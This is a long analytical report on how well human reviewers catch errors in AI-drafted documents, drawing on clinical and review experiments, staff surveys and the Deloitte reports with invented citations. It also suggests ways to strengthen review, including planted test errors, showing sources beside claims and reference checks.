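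A second Portuguese programme shows how much agreement can change once reviewers see the AI's text. It funds companies that want to expand abroad, and reviewers have to summarise each application. Reviewers had summarised 50 past applications without AI, and the average similarity between their summaries and the model's was 0.77. For 11 new applications, where reviewers could see the model's draft, it was 0.99. Marques and colleagues call this a substantial gain in alignment, but a simpler explanation is that reviewers submitted the AI's summaries almost unchanged. The summaries may have been good, but the 0.99 is not evidence of that. A company that wants to know how often its experts independently agree with the AI has to collect their answers before showing them the draft.

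### What the log leaves out

#### Whether anyone checked the unchanged text

In the dictation study, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain, and the software dropped "as needed". Neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor corrected the line, so the signed note listed a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain. An edit log would have shown that both accepted the line, but not whether either had read it.

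#### Whether an edit was a correction or a preference

*Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to AI-written hospital summaries, divides them into "global" edits, which most clinicians would make, and "personal" ones, which reflect individual style or a different threshold for including details. The distinction is especially useful for training a model on the edits, because learning one doctor's habits could make drafts worse for everyone else. But whoever sorts the edits has to guess what other clinicians would have done. Giving the same draft to several reviewers and seeing which changes they make independently would be safer, though they might all make a change out of shared habit or miss the same error.

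#### Which drafts nobody opened

A comparison of drafts with final texts can easily omit the drafts that people ignored. The hedging study excluded 35,500 of its initial 98,311 pairs of note sections because the clinician's text was empty or the specialty was missing. Some of the texts may have been empty because the clinician discarded the whole draft. Excluding those pairs was reasonable in a study of wording, but excluding them from an agreement rate would remove the clearest rejections.

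An agreement rate that counts only opened drafts can be much higher than the rate for all drafts. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 drafts, and reviewers open 600 and accept 540 unchanged. The agreement rate is 90% for opened drafts but only 54% for all drafts. The 400 unopened drafts might have been duplicates, or staff might have learned that the tool handles a certain kind of document badly. The log should therefore record when the system creates a draft, when someone first opens it, and whether they abandon it.

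#### What happens with work instructions

All these studies concern other kinds of document, and the single run that D'Souza and colleagues reported for their motor assembly can't supply an edit rate. Edits to work instructions are easier to check than edits to clinical notes, because the facts are usually in a drawing or a specification, while a doctor's note may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded. Work instructions also stay in use for longer, which gives assemblers time to report mistakes that the reviewer missed. A factory could link those reports to the original drafts and find out which errors its reviewers had left unchanged. A few months of such data would be more useful to that factory than any edit rate from a hospital.

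## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

An edit log doesn't record the errors a reviewer missed, but an experimenter who knows where the errors are can count the missed ones. Researchers have done this with messages to patients, hospital discharge notes and ratings of teaching videos. Reviewers caught about a third of the errors in one experiment, while in another, which had only one error, five out of six reviewers caught it, so the details of each experiment matter.

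### Four faulty messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) set up a task much like an ordinary approval queue. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
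- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited and only one physician corrected all four.

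For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited. At least four therefore edited the draft without fixing the error, and they would appear as active reviewers in an edit log.

Only five physicians addressed the child's ketoacidosis. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, so physicians had to think of a diagnosis that the text never mentioned. O'Kane and colleagues note that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason. But most physicians also missed the misspelled drug name, which was visible in the draft.

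Even so, in a survey after the task, 90% of participants trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that the drafts caused the misses. People also miss many errors in text that other people wrote. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. The seven statisticians who checked clinical trial tables for Lu and colleagues also worked without AI, and they found 47% of the errors.

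The physicians also had no full medical record and had never met the patients, which may have made the errors harder to notice than in a real practice. And the sample was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%.

### One invented treatment in 50 discharge notes

Song, Park and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result from a hospital in Seoul in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they took the same cases in a different order and edited drafts from a small language model that ran inside the hospital. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

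The researchers audited the 50 drafts rather than planting errors in them, and found one invented statement, that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

Five out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers a single error and the physicians had written up the same patient shortly before. A physician who remembered that the patient had no splint didn't need to check anything. Few people who approve a work instruction have just written their own version of it.

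The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues looked for the same gaps in the notes the physicians had written by hand, and 21 of 36 left out the same item. They take this as a sign that the missing items were minor, but it could also mean physicians and the model tend to miss the same things. They did not count how often physicians restored the missing items when editing, so the study has no catch rate for omissions.

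Editing did not clearly make the notes more accurate. Three other emergency physicians scored all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which. They gave the raw drafts 4.45 for correctness and the edited versions 4.38. The edited notes were more concise (4.23 versus 3.98) but slightly less complete. The raters agreed only fairly well on correctness, and the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case. The physicians seem to have mostly shortened drafts that were already good.

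### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied how people review AI judgements rather than AI text. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each quality, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own score.

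The researchers deliberately made some of the AI scores wrong by at least two points. They discarded errors that a viewer could not have confirmed from the video, which left 26. In the instructions, they warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught unearned praise (51%) more often than unearned criticism (40%), and large errors more often than small ones:

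| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Four points is the largest possible error on a scale from 1 to 5, and the experts still let 45% of those through.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would also cause a lot of work if it carried over to document review. If an AI made 1,000 suggestions and 50 were wrong, reviewers with these rates would catch 22 of the 50 but also object to 95 correct suggestions, so fewer than one in five objections would be justified.

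The experts changed only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI output without changing their own rating. That is usually the right response when the AI's score is wrong. The low figure for correct scores is more of a concern, because the AI was sometimes right when the experts were wrong. In one video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

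### What could explain the difference

| | Patient messages | Discharge notes | Teaching videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer had done before seeing the AI's output | Nothing | Written a note on the same case | Rated the same video |
| Errors | Four serious ones | One invented treatment | 26 altered scores |
| Caught | About a third | 5 of 6 physicians | 44% |
| If the reviewer does nothing | The error reaches the patient | The error stays in the note | The expert's own rating stands |

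Prior knowledge of the case is probably the main reason for the good result in Seoul. The type of error may have helped too, because a physician who knows the case can easily recognise a treatment that never happened. The video experts had also formed their own opinions beforehand, but teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, so an expert who gave a video 4 for pacing might still find the AI's 2 defensible.

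The experiments also defined a catch differently. The video experts had to say whether they agreed with each score, which prompted them to judge every planted error, but the primary care physicians had no such prompt. If people miss more than half of the errors when asked about each one, a lower catch rate in an ordinary queue is not surprising.

Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians' attention dropped because most of the drafts were fine. This may be part of the explanation, but errors were more common in their study (four of 18 drafts) than in Seoul (one invented statement in 50 drafts), where most of the physicians noticed the error.

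#### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. In the motor instruction, a reviewer might accept a torque of 25 Nm because the AI wrote it, or never think of the thread-locking compound because it was not flagged.

The mammogram experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite shows how strong the effect can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the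 figures were 80% and 20%.

Correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so these gaps overstate the harm compared with having no AI. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level that people reached without it. The same article reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check. A reviewer is therefore more likely to accept a wrong statement that a plant's missing laboratory result is unimportant than a wrong torque value, which is easy to compare with a specification.

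### Final texts that stay close to the draft

A draft can influence the final text even when it contains no error. In this effect, called anchoring, final answers move towards whatever the reviewer saw first. Chen and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of it with GPT-4. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 invented cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's replies to such questions. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the physicians had written themselves. The physicians weren't told whether a person or a model had written each draft, and they thought a person had written 31% of GPT-4's drafts, so deference to a machine can't be the whole explanation.

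Anchoring is harmful if the draft is bad. The oncologists judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's replies could put a patient at risk if nobody edited them, and that 0.6% could lead to a death, usually because the reply didn't tell the patient to seek urgent care.

The Seoul study found the same pattern a year later among physicians who had already written their own note on each case. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, their edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI draft and 0.69 against their own earlier note. For one of the six physicians, the edited notes were slightly closer to the physician's own.

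Song and colleagues argue that this explains the time saved, since people refined a text instead of composing one. The blinded raters also preferred the AI drafts to the manual notes, so making a note more like the AI draft often improved it.

### How far experts agree on what needs correcting

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what the errors were. In ordinary review, someone has to decide what counts as an error, and experts often disagree.

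Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, had nine radiologists check reports on 600 X-ray studies without knowing whether an AI model or a radiologist had written each one. Three radiologists read each report. The reviewers marked 671 sentence errors or omissions, but 553 of these (82%) were marked by only one of the three. The true disagreement was larger, because the researchers counted two radiologists as agreeing if they changed the same sentence, even in different ways.

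For example, three radiologists reviewed the same AI report on a newly placed catheter. One found a critical error in the reported tip position, another accepted the position but added a minor point about the edge of the image, and the third changed nothing.

A mark from only one radiologist could be a false alarm or a real error that the others missed, so three senior radiologists reviewed every report that anyone had marked as having a critical error. By majority decision, they dismissed some of the marks as false alarms and upheld many others. This raised the share of AI reports free of critical errors from 95.3% to 96.9%, and the share of human reports from 97.0% to 98.8%.

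Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026, *RadMatch*) gave their radiologists an easier task. They used a language model to rewrite 100 CT reports into three versions each, inserting up to seven errors per version. Two radiologists independently compared each version with the original report, so they did not have to interpret the scan. Every inserted error was meant to be significant, but of the errors the radiologists logged, they rated only 29% significant enough to change a patient's care or follow-up.

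The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which shows how far two people put items in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The radiologists scored 0.69 on the total number of errors per report and 0.40 on the number of significant errors. Leaving ties aside, the share of report pairs that two people put in the same order is:

share in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2

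That gives about 85% for total errors and 70% for significant ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Tau also would not show whether two radiologists who counted the same number of errors in a report had marked the same ones.

Reviewers probably agree more when they have a reliable text to compare the draft with. For the motor instruction, they can use the drawing and the specification to determine whether 25 Nm is wrong, but not whether a vague sentence about tidying the bench is worth correcting. Agreement on severity matters for the severity-weighted correction rate, because two reviewers who log the same edits may give them very different weights.

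#### A ceiling on the agreement rate

Disagreement among experts limits how high the agreement rate between AI and reviewer can go when reviewers judge honestly. Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers accepted 79.4% of the AI reports without changes, and the same reviewers accepted 84.5% of the reports that radiologists had written. A fair comparison therefore puts the AI reports about 5 percentage points below the radiologists' reports, rather than about 21 points below a perfect score.

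A company could find the highest acceptance rate it should expect for AI drafts by mixing some good human-written instructions into the review queue without labelling them. If reviewers accept 88% of the steps in those instructions and 86% of the AI's, the AI is doing about as well as the company's own authors. If they accept 97% of the AI's steps, the company should check whether they are still reading the drafts.

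The error count also depends on the rule for combining reviewers' marks. If Sharma and colleagues had counted an error only when at least two of the three radiologists marked it, they would have counted 118 errors instead of 671. A vendor could therefore make a product look more accurate by choosing the stricter rule, which would cut the error count for the same output by more than 80%.

### Changes to the way people review

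Researchers have tried several ways to make people check AI output more carefully, but none of the experiments described below used a work instruction, a manufacturing procedure or a compliance report. The closest is *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which used short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure, but its reviewer was an AI model.

Its list of errors would suit a test of compliance reports, though. Some wrong figures came from an earlier period, the year to date instead of the quarter, or another company, and others had transposed digits. A test report on a plant's discharges could mistakenly use last year's figure, a running total or a sister plant's figure. The researchers measured the reviewer's effort by counting the source lines it looked up, and a document system could do the same for human reviewers.

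#### Deciding before seeing the draft

If reviewers commit to their own answer first, the AI can't shape it. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. A randomised trial of clinicians diagnosing cases, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no clear benefit from this order. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using only ordinary resources, and those who got it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The 3.0-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. However, these scores measured diagnosis overall, and the order might still matter in the cases where the AI is wrong.

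In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their recorded answer in 31 of those cases and gave it up in the other 17, about a third. All the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen it first.

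Writing a draft before seeing the AI's version takes longer because the reviewer does much of the work twice. In the Seoul study, writing a note by hand and then editing the AI's version took about 102 seconds, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing alone. A company that made reviewers draft every instruction first would lose all the time saved by using AI. It makes more sense to have them look up only the few values that could injure someone if wrong, such as the torque, before opening the draft.

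#### Showing the source beside each claim

All 46 physicians in that study also saw the passages that the AI cited, and rated whether each one supported its answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they thought of the sources was closely linked to what they did next:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
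|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The sources were an effective warning when they plainly did not fit the answer, but most physicians gave up the right answer when the sources seemed to fit a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would make the answer correct.

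The 35% is based on only 23 decisions. The researchers didn't control which sources seemed convincing, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder. Since everyone saw sources, the researchers also can't separate the effect of the sources from the effect of seeing the AI's answer or thinking about the question again.

Sources are probably safer when reviewers can check them easily. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily compare 2.5 Nm with a row in a table if the row also shows the conditions, such as the plate material.

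The main drawback is the reading time. Chanda and colleagues left out questions with more than five cited passages because the passages would have taken too long to read. A reviewer could still quickly read six table rows, one for each step of the motor instruction, but a single paragraph of a compliance report could draw on dozens of longer passages.

#### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting can direct a reviewer to the words most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators who corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. In the main experiment, 24 translators worked on the same texts, six without highlights and 18 with one of three kinds of highlight. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and statements with an added "not".

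Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the critical errors, but most of them said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the highlights distracting because they often marked text that had no errors.

The effect on speed depended on the text. About two-thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long. The same proportion worked faster on social media posts, up to three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a highlighted slang phrase. Work instructions are more like the medical texts, so highlights would probably slow down review in a factory.

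One kind of highlight marked words where the translation model's uncertainty was high, and it covered all 13 planted errors in both target languages. This result may overstate how well such highlights catch a model's own mistakes, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand. The model probably assigned the inserted words a low probability, whereas models often assign a high probability to their own mistakes. Highlights based on uncertainty could therefore miss the fluent, high-confidence errors that reviewers also find hardest to see.

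#### A second reviewer

In the X-ray study, 82% of the marked errors were marked by only one radiologist, which suggests that a second reviewer would find many errors the first one missed. Litvak's AI reviewers also caught partly different sets of planted errors, and together they caught more than the best one did alone.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 44% of errors, like the video experts, and miss errors independently. Together they would catch:

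1 − 0.56 × 0.56 = 69%

Two reviewers would also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently objects to 10% of correct suggestions, 19% of those suggestions would draw an objection from at least one reviewer. The review would take twice as much staff time, plus the time needed to settle disagreements.

The 69% is likely an overestimate because reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same errors. An engineer and an assembler would probably make a better pair, even if each caught fewer errors alone. Neither study compared one reviewer with two on the same AI drafts under working conditions, so the real gain from a second reviewer is unknown.

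#### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors can be used to train reviewers, as well as to measure how many errors they catch, if the reviewers learn afterwards what they missed. The evidence that this training works is indirect. The video experts and the dermatology physicians got no feedback, so neither experiment shows whether it would have improved their catch rates.

Letting new reviewers find several errors in their first week may help. Dratsch and colleagues did the reverse, starting with ten correct suggestions to make the AI seem credible, and their radiologists then followed many of the wrong ones. General warnings seem to help less. The video experts had instructions to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, but they still missed more than half of the errors. Chanda and colleagues also cite a study in which flawed AI suggestions lowered accuracy even among physicians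 trained in AI.

Test drafts would add little to a reviewer's workload. A reviewer who handles 100 drafts a month at 12 minutes each spends 20 hours on them, and five test drafts would add an hour. An expert also has to prepare realistic errors. The feedback should cover false alarms, or reviewers may learn to object to everything.

#### Effort and time limits

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

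This creates a problem for record-keeping. If accepting takes one click but correcting takes a click, new text and a reason for the log, reviewers have an incentive to accept. The company could let reviewers change wording without giving a reason. For critical values, it could make accepting take as much effort as correcting, for example by having the reviewer select the line in the specification that gives the torque.

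Time limits have less evidence behind them. A company could set a minimum time per draft or a maximum number of drafts per day, but none of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and the quality of the result, which suggests that a fast reviewer isn't necessarily careless. Reviewers can also easily meet a minimum time by leaving the draft open while they do something else. A daily maximum is harder to evade but requires more reviewers. At 12 minutes per instruction, a reviewer can check at most 40 in an eight-hour day, so a company that drafts 200 a day would need five full-time reviewers.

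#### A trial on real work instructions

A factory could test any of these changes on its own documents by planting errors in draft work instructions, assigning the drafts at random to the usual review or the changed one, and comparing catch rates, false alarms and minutes per draft. It would need about 100 planted errors under each kind of review to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 44% to 64%. Split among 12 reviewers, those 200 errors come to roughly 17 each, or about three a month for half a year. Smaller improvements would take much longer to detect, so it makes sense to start with the change that seems likely to have the largest effect, such as looking up the critical values before opening the draft.

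## Surveys of reviewers and cases of faulty reports released

Until a factory runs such a trial, it can ask its reviewers how they work, or study organisations whose review failures became public. Most evidence of both kinds comes from hospitals and consulting firms.

### A hospital where staff checked 70% of their AI drafts

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at the largest referral hospital in western Romania between January and March 2026. They invited 315 people who write clinical or public health documents and analysed the answers of 126: 34 attending physicians, 36 residents, 36 nurses and 20 public health specialists. Fifty-six of the 126 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Most of these 56 used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries, which other clinicians rely on when they take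 over a patient's care.

On average, the 56 regular users said they verified 70.3% of AI outputs line by line before adding them to the record (95% confidence interval 65.6% to 75.0%). Thirty-six of them (64%) had found an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety, such as a wrong dose or a missing result.

The 70% is an average over people, so the share of documents checked could be different. Suppose one doctor produces 10 drafts a week and checks 90% of them, while another produces 40 and checks 50%. Their average is 70%, but together they check only 29 of 50 drafts, or 58%.

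"Line by line" also doesn't specify what people compared the draft with. A doctor can read every line of a discharge summary without opening the patient's record, and would then be unlikely to notice a missing diagnosis. For this reason, Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking such drafts against the record.

Users who trusted the AI more tended to verify less. The rank correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfectly reversed order, but the confidence interval runs from −0.53 to −0.06, so the link could be very weak. Users who had found a relevant error verified 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for the others.

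The researchers asked everything in one questionnaire, so they can't tell whether a bad experience made people more careful or whether people who checked more drafts simply found more errors. Likewise, someone who rarely checks may trust the tool because they see few errors. The 64% includes only errors that somebody noticed, so the 20 users who reported none may have had good drafts or may have missed the bad ones.

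#### Selective checking or complacency

Checking 70% of drafts could be sensible, depending on which drafts are skipped. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error, and each checks 70. The first skips 30 routine letters, which contain one of the errors. The second skips the 30 drafts that arrive at the end of a shift, which contain three. Both doctors would answer "70%" in a survey, and both might believe that they skip only the safe drafts.

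The difference would show up in the skipped drafts. For the first doctor, 3% of skipped drafts and 13% of checked drafts contain an error, while for the second, 10% of both do. A hospital could measure this by having a colleague check a sample of each doctor's skipped drafts. Stoiacovici and colleagues had only the doctors' own estimates, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish careful selection from complacency.

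The other survey answers don't settle it either. Regular users rated their trust in the AI's accuracy at 44 out of 100 on average, and 73% were concerned about factual errors, so they don't seem naive. But only about one in five knew of any hospital guidance on generative AI, which suggests that most of them decided for themselves what to leave unchecked. They also had a reason to skip checks, since they estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day and checking everything would use up part of that.

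The true verification rate is probably below 70%, because people tend to describe their own work as more careful than it is. Reviewers who check a draft can still miss errors, and in some of the experiments with planted errors reviewers missed more than half. The figure shouldn't be applied to work instructions, because these clinicians mostly used consumer chatbots on their own initiative. If a company wants reviewers to check some parts less closely, it should name those parts in the procedure instead of leaving each reviewer to choose.

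### What organisations say they require

Surveys of organisations usually rely on one person to answer for everyone. One of the larger surveys is *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees and spoke to the person responsible for technology. They asked the 700 businesses that used AI about the extent of "human oversight applied to outputs or decisions produced by AI". Of these, 67% reported significant input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

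This question is about practice, but its answer options combine "input" with "checking". A manager whose staff write detailed prompts and paste in the results could fairly choose "significant". The person in charge of technology may also not know how carefully the sales team reads its AI drafts, or even that the team uses AI.

DSIT held follow-up interviews with 100 businesses, some of which did not use AI. Most said that someone always reviewed the AI's output, but the reviewer was usually the person who had used the AI. Only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. So in many businesses people check their own drafts, which document control is meant to prevent. One large business in the farming, mining, manufacturing and energy group said that its time-saving ChatGPT tasks required no oversight.

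The consulting firm McKinsey asked about policy instead. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,719 people surveyed in May and June 2026. One item was "We have determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". Respondents could agree even if their company required review only for letters to customers, or if its staff ignored the rule. Those who credited AI with at least 5% of their company's operating profit, and with significant value, were more likely to agree. But there were only 92 of them, and well-run companies may be better at both making money from AI and writing rules.

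An earlier McKinsey survey, from March 2025, measured practice more directly. According to a summary by the website AI Native Landscape, 27% of organisations reviewed all AI-generated content before using it, and a similar share reviewed 20% or less. The 27% is compatible with DSIT's 67%, because a business that reviews half of its AI content could honestly call that significant checking. A company comparing itself with others should therefore check how the survey questions were worded before relying on the percentages.

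Figures on AI policies are even less informative about review. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), found that 49% of 347 responding insurers in 25 countries had a dedicated AI policy, up from about a quarter in 2023. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) puts the share at almost 70% among insurers that use generative AI. But an AI policy might only forbid staff to paste customers' data into a chatbot. None of these figures gives the share of organisations that require a qualified person to approve an AI draft before release.

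A review rule can also fail because the approver doesn't know which parts AI wrote. In *Why Companies Should Consider Requiring Internal Disclosure of AI Use*, the lawyers Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues (2026) note that many organisations require employees to review AI output but let them pass it on without saying that AI wrote much of it. An approver may then assume that a colleague has found and read every source in the footnotes. The lawyers suggest that employees identify the AI-written parts when a document could influence an important decision.

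### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients and to check whether the system's code matched the law. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. Unlike Purolea, Deloitte had a review process and had trained the team to use it.

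Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story, describes the 237-page report, which contained references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a federal judge. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. The first he noticed was a reference to a book supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed outside her field.

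#### How the errors got in

In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance on 2 September 2025, Deloitte (2025) traced the faulty citations to the last stage of the work. Shortly before issuing the report, the team used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, for two small tasks: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing the citations and putting them in the right style. For the second task, the team gave the AI its full source list and the draft citations.

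These tasks sound clerical, which may be why nobody checked the results more closely, but a model asked to "complete" a citation may invent the missing details. The false quotation may have come from the shortened case summary, though Deloitte's letter doesn't confirm this.

Deloitte's two accounts of the review are hard to reconcile. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in accordance with its training and policies, correcting some errors but missing others. In an apology sent to DEWR on 14 October, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Perhaps the review took place but fell short of the firm's own rules. Deloitte did not name the person who approved the report in either letter. A log with the AI's output, the reviewer's edits and the sign-off would have shown whether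 the review met those rules and who approved the report.

#### How it came out, and what Deloitte repaid

Rudge alerted the media. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four academic sources. DEWR called the allegations serious and wanted Deloitte's response by the end of the day. On 27 August, DEWR forwarded more questions from the newspaper, this time about court cases. Deloitte then reviewed the whole report again and found further errors.

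The revised version came out in early October without the judge's supposed words and the nonexistent reports, and with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The department said that the substance and the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract's original value. (Some later coverage gives the refund as $290,000, but that is the value of the whole contract in US dollars.)

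The recommendations may well have been sound, since much of the work involved examining computer code. But Rudge considered the misquotation of the judge more serious than the invented books, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was following the law.

#### Which check would have caught it

Software could have compared the finished reference list with the source list the team had given the AI and flagged every title that appeared only in the finished list. An exact-text search of the judgment would have shown that the quotation was not in it. If the report had 150 references, a person spending five minutes on each could have looked them all up in about 12 hours.

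Either check has to come after the last use of AI. If a colleague tidies the footnotes with a chatbot after the sign-off, the result is a new version that needs its own review.

A specialist reader would have been another good check. Rudge recognised that the book was false without looking anything up, because he knew the author's work. A general reviewer would probably have found the title plausible.

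### University mergers in Western Australia

A year after the apology, Deloitte was in trouble over another government report. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* relays an October 2026 investigation by The Guardian into a study of possible mergers among three universities, for which the state had paid $166,000. The study contained AI-invented references, and at least two of its totals were wrong:

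| Scenario | Amounts to add | Total in the study | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge Curtin and the University of Western Australia, high cost | $514m + $145m | $399m | $659m |
| Merge all three universities, low cost | $396m + $116m | $823m | $512m |

The two mistakes go in opposite directions, so they reverse a comparison. By the study's totals, even a cheap merger of all three universities would cost more than twice as much as an expensive merger of two. If the amounts in the second column are right, the three-way merger would cost less.

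A government spokesperson said the state had been assured that the errors did not affect the modelling or the conclusions. That could be true if someone copied the wrong totals into the text after the modelling. But an official who relied on the printed totals would still have compared the options wrongly.

Deloitte disclosed in the study that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The Guardian also found a link to a World Health Organization report that carried a ChatGPT tag. Neither fact shows that AI caused the wrong totals, since people make such mistakes too. UA.News doesn't identify who approved the study, so this case is less well documented than the first.

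Simple software could have caught most of the known errors. It could have added up the amounts, as PROVE does for clinical trial tables, although a person would still have to find out whether the total or one of the parts was wrong. It could also have looked up the references and searched for outdated names, such as "Curtin University of Technology", which the study used repeatedly although the university dropped that name in 2010.

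The state has asked for a refund and a corrected version. Stephen Bartos, a professor at the University of Canberra, thinks the government may need a new report or a full manual review. That seems reasonable, because a reader who has found wrong totals and invented references has little reason to trust the figures that nobody has rechecked.

### Who finds the errors

Several other organisations have published documents with invented or faulty references. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) covers a Canadian health study. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* and The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) cover marketing publications, not work for clients. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by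 AI Hallucinations* covers official documents, including two reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Document | Who reported the errors | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's health study for Newfoundland and Labrador | The Independent, a news outlet | Invented studies |
| EY Canada's study of loyalty programmes | GPTZero, an AI-detection company | A McKinsey report that doesn't exist |
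| Four PwC Middle East reports | GPTZero | Links to pages that lack the evidence or don't exist |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | The news site News24 and the rights group Article One | At least 6 invented sources out of 67 |
| An ENISA threat report | Researchers at a German public university | 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 |

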